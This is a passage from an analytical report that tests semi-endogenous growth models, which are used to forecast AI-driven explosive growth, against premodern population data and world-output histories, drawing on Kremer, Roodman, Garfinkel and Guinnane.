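# Can semi-endogenous growth models be trusted to forecast AI-driven growth? The test against economic history

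## The growth models to be judged and what each predicts

Semi-endogenous growth theory is a family of economic models that explain why living standards rise. In these models, people find ideas that improve technology, but each further percentage gain in technology takes more research than the one before, so growth lasts only if research effort keeps growing. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gave the theory its standard form in 1995, though Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had already derived its central result in the 1960s. "Endogenous" means that the model explains where new technology comes from. The "semi" was added because the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the basic model takes as given.

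Forecasters now use these models to ask how fast an economy could grow once artificial intelligence (AI) does the work of people. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argued that AI able to replace human workers could plausibly bring explosive growth, meaning growth of world output above 30 percent a year. Part of their case is historical. Semi-endogenous models, they wrote, adequately explain "recent and distant economic history", and they gave three supports:

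- Growth accelerated under Malthusian conditions, that is, when better technology raised population and left income per person unchanged.
- Growth of world output stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century, as population growth slowed in middle- and high-income countries.
- The fastest long-run economic growth on record has been about as fast as the fastest population growth, on the order of 3 percent a year.

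Erdil and Besiroglu qualified this claim, granting that economists dispute the quality of the data for the distant past and that theories that treat institutions as the main cause of growth deserve some weight. They also thought the case for explosive growth would remain persuasive even if the historical account were wrong.

No economy on record has replaced most of its workers and researchers with machines, so forecasters need an equation that links more research to better technology. They usually choose the semi-endogenous one. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) joins several semi-endogenous research sectors into a network and derives the condition under which growth explodes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from Jones's 1995 model and uses its technology term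 to represent the efficiency of AI algorithms.

A different growth model can give a different forecast. In a semi-endogenous model the scarce thing is research labour, so automating research removes the constraint. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that other forces limit growth in several rival models. In one group, faster innovation shortens the time for which each innovator earns a profit, which discourages further research, and automating research may then fail to raise the growth rate at all. (A separate route to very fast growth, through machines that build more machines, needs no theory of ideas.)

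### Output, ideas and the idea production function

All the models below share a production function, an equation for how inputs make output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1, commonly about one third. A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined labour and capital, which economists use as their measure of technology.

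The exponents on K and L add up to 1 because doubling capital and labour with the same technology doubles output. A firm that wants to double its production of computer chips can build a second, identical factory and hire an identical workforce, without having to invent the chip again. Doubling technology as well quadruples output.

This follows from a property of ideas that Paul Romer put at the centre of growth theory in 1990. Ideas are nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares computers with software. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but someone needs to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Income per person thus depends on capital *per person* but on the *total* stock of ideas. Jones (2022), in lecture slides with the same title, compares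 two simplified equations. In one, income per person is the idea stock raised to a power; in the other, it is capital per person raised to a power. Even if the exponents are equal, a growing population readily raises the total stock of ideas by adding researchers, but does not by itself raise capital per person.

What remains is to say where ideas come from. The idea production function does that:

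dA/dt = δ × X^λ × A^φ

The left side is the amount of new technology that appears per unit of time. X is research effort, for instance the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a year, but if λ = 0.5, they find only 1.41 times as many.

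The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing technology affects the search for more. When φ is positive, past discoveries make researchers more productive, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares to standing on the shoulders of earlier researchers. When φ is negative, past discoveries make new ones harder to find, which he compares to fishing in a pond where others have already taken the easiest catch. Semi-endogenous models require only that φ is below 1, so they allow both cases. With a φ of 0.5, for example, old ideas help, but not enough for a constant research effort to keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate.

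### Long-run growth

Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of technology, g_A:

g_A = δ × X^λ / A^(1−φ)

For this rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, g_X. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times g_A. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the central result of the theory:

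g_A = [λ/(1−φ)] × g_X

The ratio λ/(1−φ), the research elasticity, is the percentage by which technology ends up higher when research effort is permanently 1 percent higher. An economy that starts away from this path moves toward it. If technology grows too fast, A^(1−φ) grows faster than X^λ and technology growth slows; if it grows too slowly, the reverse happens.

On a balanced growth path, where output, technology and capital each grow at a constant rate, researchers are a constant share of the workforce. Research effort then grows only as fast as the population, so population growth determines long-run growth. Jones argues in the 2021 paper that schooling makes each researcher more productive, but because years of schooling cannot rise without limit, education raises the level of effective research and not its permanent growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) adds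 saving to the model and also finds that population growth drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mainly affect levels. It also finds that the innovation process can itself generate instability, so the economy approaches a balanced path smoothly only under certain conditions.

Erdil and Besiroglu draw a research elasticity of 0.32 from a 2020 study of US productivity. With that elasticity, if research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology grows 0.32 × 4, or about 1.3 percent a year. If the growth of effort drops to 1 percent, technology growth eventually falls by three quarters, to about 0.3 percent, even though research effort is still rising.

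The same number implies that permanently doubling research effort leaves technology about 25 percent higher in the long run than it would otherwise have been. To double technology, effort has to rise almost ninefold.

The elasticity alone doesn't determine when the slowdown in that example should show up in the data. Jones's 2021 paper gives a formula for how long growth takes to move halfway to its new long-run rate, and that time depends on 1−φ as well as the elasticity. With λ = 1, an elasticity of 0.32 puts 1−φ at about 3.1, and the formula gives 22 years for half of the fall from 1.3 to 0.3 percent. With λ = 0.5 and the same elasticity, it gives about 45 years.

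### Reading other authors' exponents

The symbol φ means different things in different papers. Erdil and Besiroglu write the idea production function for the *growth rate* of technology, with −φ as the exponent on A, so their φ equals 1−φ in this report's notation, and their λ/φ ≈ 0.32 is the research elasticity. Jones (2021) and Trammell and Korinek use β for this report's 1−φ. A φ of 3 in Erdil and Besiroglu's main text is therefore a φ of −2 here. Reading it as a φ of 3 in this report's notation would turn an ordinary estimate into a model in which growth explodes without any AI.

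In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu switch to the usual φ and also change the parameter values. Drawing on surveys of published estimates, they set φ at 0.8 and the exponent on research labour at 0.2, which makes the elasticity 1, compared with 0.32 in the main text. They use the appendix to support their claim about the fastest growth on record, and in it they derive growth of about 1.5 times the rate of population growth. Solving the appendix's equations gives roughly 1.4 times for output per person and 2.4 times for total output. With the main text's elasticity, output per person would grow at less than half the rate of population growth. The predicted limit on growth in output per person therefore differs by a factor of three between the paper's two elasticities.

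A smaller difference is in what technology, A, multiplies. In the production function above, it multiplies capital and labour together, and output per person grows faster than A, at g_A/(1−α), because people invest part of the extra output in more capital. With α at one third, TFP growth of 1.3 percent produces growth in output per person of about 1.9 percent. In Jones's growth accounting in the 2021 paper, technology multiplies labour alone, so output per person grows at the same rate as A. An elasticity estimated under one convention needs to be converted before it is used under the other.

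### Three rivals

The oldest alternative is the exogenous growth model, which goes back to Robert Solow in the 1950s. It keeps the production function but drops the idea production function. Technology improves at a rate the model takes as given, say 1.3 percent a year. Capital accumulates until it grows as fast as output, and from then on technology alone determines how fast income per person grows. Because the model leaves out research, it can't be used to predict how automating research would affect technology.

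Romer's model of 1990, along with others from the same years by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, has an idea production function with φ equal to exactly 1. A then cancels out of the growth equation:

g_A = δ × X^λ

Growth now depends on the *amount* of research effort, whereas in the semi-endogenous model it depends on how fast that effort grows. A government that moves more people into research permanently raises the growth rate. But a growing population also raises it. With λ = 1 and research effort rising 4 percent a year, the growth rate would double about every 18 years. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, notes that this conflicts sharply with twentieth-century experience.

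Economists who wanted to keep the lasting effect of research policy, without runaway growth, found a way in the late 1990s. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* begins from the observation that larger markets in rich countries had led to more research and yet to flat or falling growth rates. In Young's model, and in related ones by Pietro Peretto, Howitt and others, a larger economy also has more kinds of product, and researchers spread themselves across them. These are the fully endogenous models, usually called Schumpeterian after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. If the number of product lines is proportional to the workforce L, growth becomes

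g_A = δ × (X/L)^λ

X/L is research intensity, researchers as a share of the workforce. A constant share sustains constant growth indefinitely, whatever happens to population.

One equation covers all the models that explain technology. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, uses a version of it to organise the statistical tests between them. With κ (kappa) for how fast product lines multiply as the workforce grows, it reads

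dA/dt = δ × (X/L^κ)^λ × A^φ

Romer's model has φ = 1 and κ = 0, the semi-endogenous model has φ below 1 and κ = 0, and the Schumpeterian model has φ = 1 and κ = 1. A hybrid of the last two has φ below 1 and κ between 0 and 1, so proliferating products absorb some of the extra research but not all of it. Long-run growth in the hybrid still depends on population growth, so evidence that products proliferate is not by itself evidence for the Schumpeterian model.

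The table shows each model's long-run prediction when one thing changes and the rest stays fixed. "Larger population" means a one-time increase that leaves the population growth rate unchanged.

| Model | Larger population | Higher research intensity | Slower population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | No change in technology or in income per person | No effect on technology | Same growth of income per person; a somewhat higher level, since each worker has more capital |
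| Romer (φ = 1) | Permanently faster growth | Permanently faster growth | Growth still accelerates, but more gradually; with a constant population it stays constant |
| Semi-endogenous (φ < 1) | Higher level of technology and income; growth rises only for a time | Higher level of technology; growth rises only for a time | Slower growth of income per person, in proportion, after a delay |
| Schumpeterian (φ = 1, κ = 1) | Same growth; a higher level of income if more product variety is useful | Permanently faster growth | Technology in each product line grows as before; any gains from new varieties arrive more slowly |

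These predictions apply to whatever group of people shares ideas, which today is close to the whole world. Luxembourg, for example, relies on inventions made elsewhere. So comparing a country's population growth with its own income growth is a poor test of any of the idea-based models, and Jones repeatedly warns against it.

The models in the table differ sharply, but only about the long run. When φ is close to 1, a "temporary" rise in growth can last for generations. If φ is 0.95 and technology is growing at 2 percent a year, against a long-run rate of 1 percent, the half-life formula implies that growth takes about 800 years to fall halfway, to 1.5 percent. A historian of productivity could not tell this economy from one where φ is exactly 1. Jones concedes in the 2004 chapter that the evidence against Romer's model does not rule out a value of 0.95.

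A theoretical argument also favours semi-endogenous models, because the Schumpeterian result holds only if two parameters take exact values. If κ is a little below 1, research per product line grows with population and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If κ is above 1, research per line falls toward zero and only the gains from new varieties remain, which again depend on population growth. Nobody has given a compelling reason why product lines should multiply in exact proportion to people. Semi-endogenous models also rest on an exact assumption, that population grows in proportion to its own size. Jones replies that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number, and that past population growth is simply a fact. This is a fair answer for the past but a weaker one for a future in which birth rates keep falling. In any case, a model that needs exact parameter values may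 still describe the world.

### Three standards for trusting a model

"The model explains history" can mean at least three things, and they do not give a forecaster the same licence.

The weakest is that the model fits past data, meaning that its output resembles the record for some choice of δ, λ and φ. This is not hard with three adjustable numbers and uncertain measures of research effort, and several of the models above can fit the same century.

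The evidence for a model is stronger if it predicts data that nobody used to build or fit it, but even this doesn't show why growth happens. In the 2004 chapter, Jones describes drawing a trend line through US income per person from 1870 to 1929 and extending it for seven decades, where it lands very near the actual figure. That is a remarkable prediction, but the line doesn't account for researchers or ideas, so it can't show what would happen if the number of researchers rose tenfold.

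Answering that question requires the third standard, that the model's mechanism is the true one. A barometer predicts rain quite well, but turning its needle by hand does not change the weather. Forecasters who put AI into an idea production function likewise intervene in the model. They raise X by unprecedented means, to levels far outside the record, and assume that technology responds with the same λ and φ as before. That assumption is sound only if research effort causes technology to improve in the way the equation describes, and continues to do so at the new scale.

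Semi-endogenous models can fit the historical data equally well and still predict different responses to a sudden increase in research. Trammell and Korinek note that the best-known estimates pin down the ratio of λ to 1−φ but don't show whether both numbers are high or both very low. For example, λ = 0.32 with φ = 0 and λ = 0.032 with φ = 0.9 both give a research elasticity of 0.32 and identical long-run growth. If research effort jumped tenfold overnight, the first economy would immediately find new ideas about 2.1 times as fast, while the second would speed up by less than 8 percent and take far longer to reach the same gain. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, questions whether λ is constant. Standard models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there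 already are. The essay calls this implausible for the numbers that automation could bring, because researchers can divide a problem into only so many useful parallel tasks, but it still considers a technological explosion the more likely outcome.

By these standards, the three pieces of evidence Erdil and Besiroglu cite differ in strength. Steady growth in the modern era is almost purely a case of fit, because Jones wrote the 1995 model partly to accommodate it. The Malthusian acceleration is closer to a prediction, because the model was motivated by a twentieth-century puzzle, but its equations also imply accelerating growth when technology limits population. The match between the fastest economic growth and the fastest population growth falls between the two, because the predicted ceiling depends on an elasticity that someone has to choose first. None of the three is direct evidence about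 the mechanism. Erdil and Besiroglu seem aware of this. They decline to put high confidence in explosive growth partly because the forecast applies the models outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

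## Checking the models against population and technology before 1800

For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. If more people also found more ideas, each advance should have brought the next one sooner, and population growth should have sped up as population rose. World population did grow far faster in 1800 than in 10,000 BC, and Erdil and Besiroglu count that acceleration as evidence for semi-endogenous models. But the models produce an acceleration only for some parameter values, and most figures for early populations are close to guesswork, both of which could weaken the evidence.

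### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two ideas: technology limits population, and population produces technology. Output comes from people and land:

Y = A × N^(1−α) × T^α

N is population and T is land. The amount of land never changes, so T can equal 1 and drop out. The letter α now means land's share of output, roughly what landowners would collect in rent, and no longer capital's share. (Kremer's own α is labour's share.) Dividing by N gives income per person:

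y = A / N^α

With the same technology, more people on the same land means less for each of them.

Next comes the Malthusian assumption. At some income level ȳ, births just balance deaths. Population grows when income is above that level and shrinks when it is below. In the simplest version population adjusts at once, so income always equals ȳ, and the population that a given technology can support is

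N = (A/ȳ)^(1/α)

Population therefore grows 1/α times as fast as technology. If α is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 3 percent more people.

For the other half of the loop, Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Because ideas are nonrival, everyone can use each invention, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population: g_A = δ × N. Together the two halves give

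g_N = (δ/α) × N

If population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. This is hyperbolic growth, and its curve becomes infinite at a finite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and put that date, presumably in jest, at Friday, 13 November 2026. Kremer's fuller model avoids this outcome by letting birth rates fall once people become rich.

Under Malthusian conditions, the rival models instead predict that population grows at a constant rate. This holds whether technology improves at a constant rate set outside the model or follows a Schumpeterian model with a constant share of researchers. A real acceleration before 1800 would therefore count against both.

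Kremer also considered that poor people may have less chance to invent. If so, a densely populated country could be less inventive than a sparsely populated one at a given time, which might explain low research output in China and India. The prediction over time still holds, because income per person stays near ȳ while population rises. Davidson (2021) argues more generally in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years because higher output increased labour, capital and technology.

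### When a semi-endogenous model accelerates

The simple version sets φ to 1, as Romer did, so it is not yet semi-endogenous. Kremer repeated the derivation with Jones's general equation. When the whole population does the research, technology grows at

g_A = δ × N^λ / A^(1−φ)

A population of N can exist only if technology has reached ȳ × N^α. Substituting this for A, and multiplying by 1/α to get from technology growth to population growth, gives

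g_N = constant × N^(λ − α(1−φ))

The exponent has a simple interpretation. A population that is 1 percent larger finds ideas λ percent faster. But it could grow to that size only because technology was already α percent better, and better technology makes the next percentage gain harder to find, by α(1−φ) percent. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than α(1−φ), or equivalently if

λ/(1−φ) > α

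Population growth speeds up as population rises only if the research elasticity exceeds land's share of output. If the two are equal, population grows at a constant rate, as in the exogenous model. If the elasticity is smaller, population growth slows as population rises.

Before putting the modern elasticity of 0.32 into this condition, it is worth checking that the units match. In Kremer's equation A multiplies all the inputs together, so it is TFP, and the US estimate behind the 0.32 also measures technology by TFP. Adding capital to the model makes no difference as long as capital keeps pace with output and α remains land's share of total output. (Had the 0.32 been for technology that multiplies labour alone, it would convert to 0.21, with labour's share at two thirds.)

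With λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3.1, a land share of 0.2 gives an exponent of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, so growth accelerates. With a land share of 0.33, the exponent is 1 − 1.02 = −0.02, and growth no longer accelerates. The table shows the same calculation for other parameter values.

| Parameters | λ | 1−φ | Research elasticity | Exponent if α = 0.1 | Exponent if α = 0.2 | Exponent if α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
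| Kremer | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| Modern US estimate, no duplication | 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| Modern US estimate, with duplication | 0.5 | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

Land's share of output is uncertain over the range that matters. Kremer called one third a generous estimate, because landlords usually took less than half the crop from sharecroppers, and even very poor economies spend effort on preparing food, making clothes and building shelter. In examples that include capital, he used a share of 0.1.

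Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, also used 0.1 as the share of natural resources, and concluded that growth accelerates even with pessimistic modern parameters. He reworked the US estimate for a model in which research uses up output instead of researchers' time, and got a φ of −3, far above the −9 at which growth would stop accelerating. But that threshold depends on land's share, since it comes from setting λ = 1 and α = 0.1 in the condition above. If land's share were 0.25 or more, a φ of −3 would no longer be enough for growth to accelerate. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, likewise found that Kremer's model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when a key parameter is taken from newer data.

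The table also shows that a model can predict accelerating growth but far too little acceleration. In the figures Kremer used, population rose from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 720 million in 1750, and its growth rate rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0045 to 0.45 percent a year. Over that range, an exponent of 1 multiplies the growth rate by 180. An exponent of 0.38 multiplies it by about 7, and the 0.13 from Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix only doubles it. Since φ is below 1, the exponent cannot exceed λ, so growth proportional to population requires a λ of at least 1, which rules out researchers duplicating each other's work.

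Kremer found one pair of parameters that fits both the ancient and the modern record. An exponent of 1 before the modern era, combined with modern TFP growth of 2 percent and population growth of 1 percent, gives λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5. The implied research elasticity is 2, about six times the modern estimate. The two differ mainly because Kremer used population as a proxy for research effort even in the modern period, while the modern estimate uses research effort itself, which has grown much faster than population.

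A defender of the semi-endogenous model could answer, quite plausibly, that φ was higher in the past, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. In that case, a different φ produced the ancient acceleration, so that acceleration no longer supports the parameter values used in AI forecasts.

### Kremer's regression

Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. The estimates for 10,000 BC to 1900 came from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). He regressed the annual population growth rate in each of 37 periods on the population at the start of the period. Each additional billion people was associated with growth 0.524 percentage points faster, with a standard error of 0.026. The constant term was almost zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth.

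The coefficient hardly changed, at 0.504, when Kremer gave longer periods more weight, though the share of variation explained fell to 62 percent. Three other population series gave coefficients between 0.50 and 0.82. Kremer also estimated the exponent on population rather than assuming it, getting values between 0.9 and 1.4 depending on the weighting and on whether the sample included the years after 1960. Kremer advised treating these exponents with caution.

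However, the fit depends heavily on the modern era. Eleven of the 37 periods begin in 1800 or later, and they contain all the largest populations and nearly all the fastest growth. Early periods barely affect the regression because it measures growth in percentage points. For the 5 million people alive in 5000 BC, the coefficient implies growth of about 0.003 percent a year, while the atlas figures imply 0.034 percent. The model's estimate is too low by a factor of about 13, but the error is tiny compared with growth of 2 percent a year in the 1960s.

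Averages over long periods avoid this problem. By Kremer's figures, population grew 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, and 0.073 percent a year from then until 1600. Growth doubled, but it would have risen far more if it were proportional to population, as the simple model assumes. That model can reproduce both averages only if its coefficient is almost ten times as large before the year 1 as after it. With a constant coefficient, an exponent on population of only about 0.25 fits both averages. This estimate is rough and depends on the dates chosen, but it is much closer to the 0.38 of the semi-endogenous model with a land share of 0.2 than to Kremer's 1.

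The first millennium fits especially badly. Population grew 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 200 BC, but only 0.04 percent a year between the years 1 and 1000, even though there were several times as many people by then. Kremer argues that wars and epidemics hide the trend over short periods. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death were certainly large enough to do so. In the weighted regression, the link between population and growth is statistically significant for every sample that ends after 4000 BC.

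Even a perfect fit would not determine λ and φ separately, because the regression estimates only the combination λ − α(1−φ). With a land share of one third, λ = 0 and φ = 4 also give an exponent of 1. Technology's growth would then depend on its existing level and not on the number of people. Kremer used other evidence to reject this alternative. If φ were 4, the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have raised its growth rate eightfold, which did not happen. And among regions that had no contact with each other, those that began with more people had advanced further.

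### Five regions cut off from each other

The end of the last ice age produced something closer to an experiment than world totals, which provide only a single history. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges that had joined the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If all five began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people, so Kremer's model predicts that they advanced faster. European voyages later restored contact, and Kremer compared the regions as they stood around 1500.

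| Region | Land area (thousand km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Population around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84,000 | 4.85 | 407 million |
| Americas | 38,400 | 0.36 | 14 million |
| Australia | 7,700 | 0.026 | 200,000 |
| Tasmania | 68 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 1,200 to 5,000 |
| Flinders Island | 0.7 | 0 | none |

The ranking by technology matches the ranking by area. The Old World led, and the Americas followed with farming, cities and the calendars of the Maya and Aztecs. Australia came third, with people who hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked some mainland tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. There are 120 ways to order five regions, so the probability of a perfect match by chance is 1 in 120.

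Those odds apply only if chance is the only alternative to population as an explanation. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals, and more places where farming can begin. Jared Diamond argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia led largely because it had most of the crops and large animals that people could domesticate, while the Americas had few such animals and Australia had none. Diamond also argued, as Roodman mentions, that Africa's north-south orientation put ecological barriers in the way of innovations. Any of these differences could put the Old World first and Australia third even if population had no effect on ideas.

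Crops and animals don't easily explain the rest of the ranking, because neither mainland Australians nor Tasmanians farmed. Even if geography fully explains the order of the three largest regions, there is only a 1 in 20 chance that Tasmania and Flinders Island would happen to rank fourth and fifth. Kremer notes that Diamond attributed Tasmania's low level of technology to its small population. But that low level partly reflects lost skills, and the basic model describes only how people gain them. A few thousand people might be too few to preserve a craft, but that doesn't show that a billion people invent faster than half a billion.

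Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. The calculation assumes equally good land everywhere and sets research productivity so that the Old World reaches its actual density in 1500. It gives 0.034 people per square kilometre for Australia, close to the estimated 0.026, but only 0.056 for the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate. It also requires a coefficient about six times as large as the one in the regression. Kremer narrowed the gap for the Americas by starting from a larger world population in 10,000 BC and separating sub-Saharan Africa from the rest of the Old World.

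The comparison of isolated regions is still the best evidence from the period that larger populations develop more technology, because it does not depend on dates or growth rates in ancient population series. It counts against a technology trend that is the same everywhere, and against Schumpeterian models in which only the share of researchers matters. It does not favour semi-endogenous models over Romer's, since larger isolated regions become more technologically advanced in both.

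### Where the population figures come from

Kremer's regression, by contrast, is only as reliable as the population figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at those figures and judged results that rest on them to be unreliable. Guinnane wrote that the figures before 1500 are "little more than guesses" for most countries. McEvedy and Jones themselves acknowledged that they had sometimes made figures up, though not often.

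Where they had a census, they worked backward from it, often across many centuries. Their evidence for Burma is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onward, yet their figures begin in 400 BC. Where they knew little about a country, they borrowed figures from one that seemed similar, so Afghanistan has exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. In about a third of the countries, population exactly doubles between the years 1 and 1000. For places such as medieval Poland, they considered what kind of economy the country had and how many people it could probably support.

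The last method makes the test partly circular. Kremer's model assumes that technology determines population. If McEvedy and Jones estimated a region's population from its farming methods, they built the same assumption into their figures, so a match between the model and those figures is not evidence for the assumption.

It is less clear that McEvedy and Jones built the acceleration into their population estimates. Kremer argued that any bias would understate it, because they thought of population as rising after a major invention and then levelling off, and because filling gaps with constant growth would hide an acceleration. Random errors would also weaken the evidence for the model, since a population figure that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. But Guinnane shows that the errors are not random. McEvedy and Jones rounded large populations more coarsely than small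 ones, and countries that share a borrowed growth rate also share its error.

The most important figure is world population in the year 1, which McEvedy and Jones put at 170 million. They defended a low number partly because it fitted "the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they expected. John Durand, another historian of population, gave a range with a midpoint of 300 million. If Durand's midpoint replaces theirs and the other figures stay the same, average growth falls slightly instead of rising, from 0.043 percent a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1 to 0.037 percent a year between then and 1600. Kremer is right that a preference for smooth exponential growth would not by itself create a hyperbola, but here it removed a thousand years of near-stagnation that would have been evidence against one.

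The figures before that are no better. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Guinnane mainly criticizes studies that compare countries, and some national errors should cancel out in a world total, but not those that come from a shared belief about how populations grow. Population clearly grew much faster in the eighteenth century than in the Stone Age, but the figures cannot show whether the growth rate rose steadily in between.

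### Curves fitted to world output

Later work replaced population with gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. For the period before 1500, this mostly repeats the population test. Roodman multiplied population figures from McEvedy and Jones's atlas by estimates of income per person, which rose only from 400 dollars a year in 10,000 BC to 566 dollars in 1500, so nearly all the growth in the series up to that date is population growth.

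Roodman's contribution was a better statistical model. In simplified form, output Y grows at the rate

g_Y = s × Y^B + d + random shocks

where s and d are constants. B plays the same part as the exponent on population in Kremer's model. If B is 0, growth is exponential apart from the shocks, and if B is anything above 0, growth is hyperbolic. Kremer had treated each period's error as separate from the growth process. In Roodman's version a shock such as a plague changes the level of output and therefore all later growth. Fitted to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047.

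Most historical figures for world output lie near the middle of the range generated by the model in Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), but Roodman had fitted the model to those same figures. In a harder test, he fitted it only to data before a given date and then predicted the next observation. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated histories. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the model by then had data on earlier industrial growth, and the figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

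Robin Hanson, an economist, proposed a different shape in 2000. In Hanson's model, world output is a sum of several exponential curves, each with its own constant growth rate. The slowest dominates while people live by foraging, a faster one overtakes it with farming, and a still faster one with industry. The model reproduces sudden transitions, but Roodman notes that it treats all the later revolutions as already under way two million years ago, too small to measure. Nothing in the model links growth to the number of people, so it is not semi-endogenous. Hanson also extrapolated from the past transitions to a next one in which output doubles within days.

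Garfinkel argued that growth changed only once, rising over the few centuries around the Industrial Revolution, and had followed no hyperbolic trend before that. Garfinkel reviewed several datasets, including archaeological ones that economists had not used, and found almost nothing to suggest that the modern rise continued an older trend. The best-founded datasets were "at least weakly in tension" with such a trend. Garfinkel's reading on the history of agriculture also suggested that Kremer's model overstates innovation's role in premodern growth. For example, farmers can feed more people by clearing land, without inventing anything. But Garfinkel did not claim to have shown that premodern growth was flat, and described the state of knowledge as significant ignorance.

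In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to show an acceleration, but thought that losing them should mostly return people to their prior view. He argued that a model with separate growth eras has more parameters to adjust, and that growth after 1500, where the data are better, looks like continuous acceleration. Garfinkel answered that this later growth cannot decide the matter, because every theory of the Industrial Revolution is meant to explain it. Only Kremer's theory predicts that growth was already rising long before. Christiano has a point about forecasters who simply extrapolate world output, since they have no reason to throw away the best data, but Garfinkel's answer is stronger when the aim is to test the semi-endogenous mechanism.

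Roodman also replied to Garfinkel that the important question is whether B is above 0, and that Garfinkel had at times argued only against a B of 1. Garfinkel conceded this. Roodman added that nobody can say which curve fits better without stating how the random errors behave, which Kremer had at least tried to do. Roodman granted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, perhaps all of them now past, but knew of no simple theory that produces such episodes.

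They also disagreed about what Kremer's model leaves out. Garfinkel found it suspicious that institutions, culture and energy supply play no separate part. Roodman answered that economists already define "technology" as whatever raises output from given inputs, including institutions. That definition is correct, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any cause of growth can then count as an idea. Such a broad definition also matters for AI, because automated researchers might design better chips much sooner than better governments.

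Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, a retrospective on this debate, called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. The data before 1500 do seem ambiguous, and the fit is reasonable mostly because of the later data.

### What would count as a pass

A fair test would fix the prediction in advance and compare it only with data from before about 1700. The values of λ and φ would come from modern research data, and land's share would come from records of rents. With λ = 1 and 1−φ = 3.1, the predicted exponent is 0.69 for a land share of 0.1 and 0.38 for a share of 0.2. The model would pass if the exponent estimated from population figures not inferred from farming methods was clearly above zero and consistent with the predicted value. If land's share were one third, the same parameters would predict no acceleration, so a clear acceleration would be evidence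 against them.

Garfinkel proposed a simpler standard, that the exponent from 5000 BC to 1700 should not be significantly below 0.5. That would be too strict for a semi-endogenous model with a land share of 0.2, because with good enough data the model would fail even if it were true. Garfinkel's rough estimate, from the atlas figures up to 1700, runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes growth proportional to population but includes both 0.38 and zero. It therefore doesn't show whether growth accelerated slowly or not at all, and the semi-endogenous model has neither passed nor failed by this standard.

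Population histories of separate regions would test the models better than another curve fitted to the world total. The Americas before 1500 would be the obvious choice because they were a large region that developed on its own, and Roodman considered using them for an independent test. But McEvedy and Jones give figures for only seven dates up to 1500, and Roodman judged the series too short and too uncertain for such a test.

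## Checking the models against the Industrial Revolution and the fall in birth rates

The data are more reliable after 1700, and nobody disputes that growth accelerated. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) cites data from Robert Lucas in which world income per person grew 0.17 percent a year from 1750 to 1850, 0.88 percent from 1850 to 1950 and 2.2 percent from 1950 to 1990. Population growth rose too, peaked in the 1960s and then slowed as birth rates fell.

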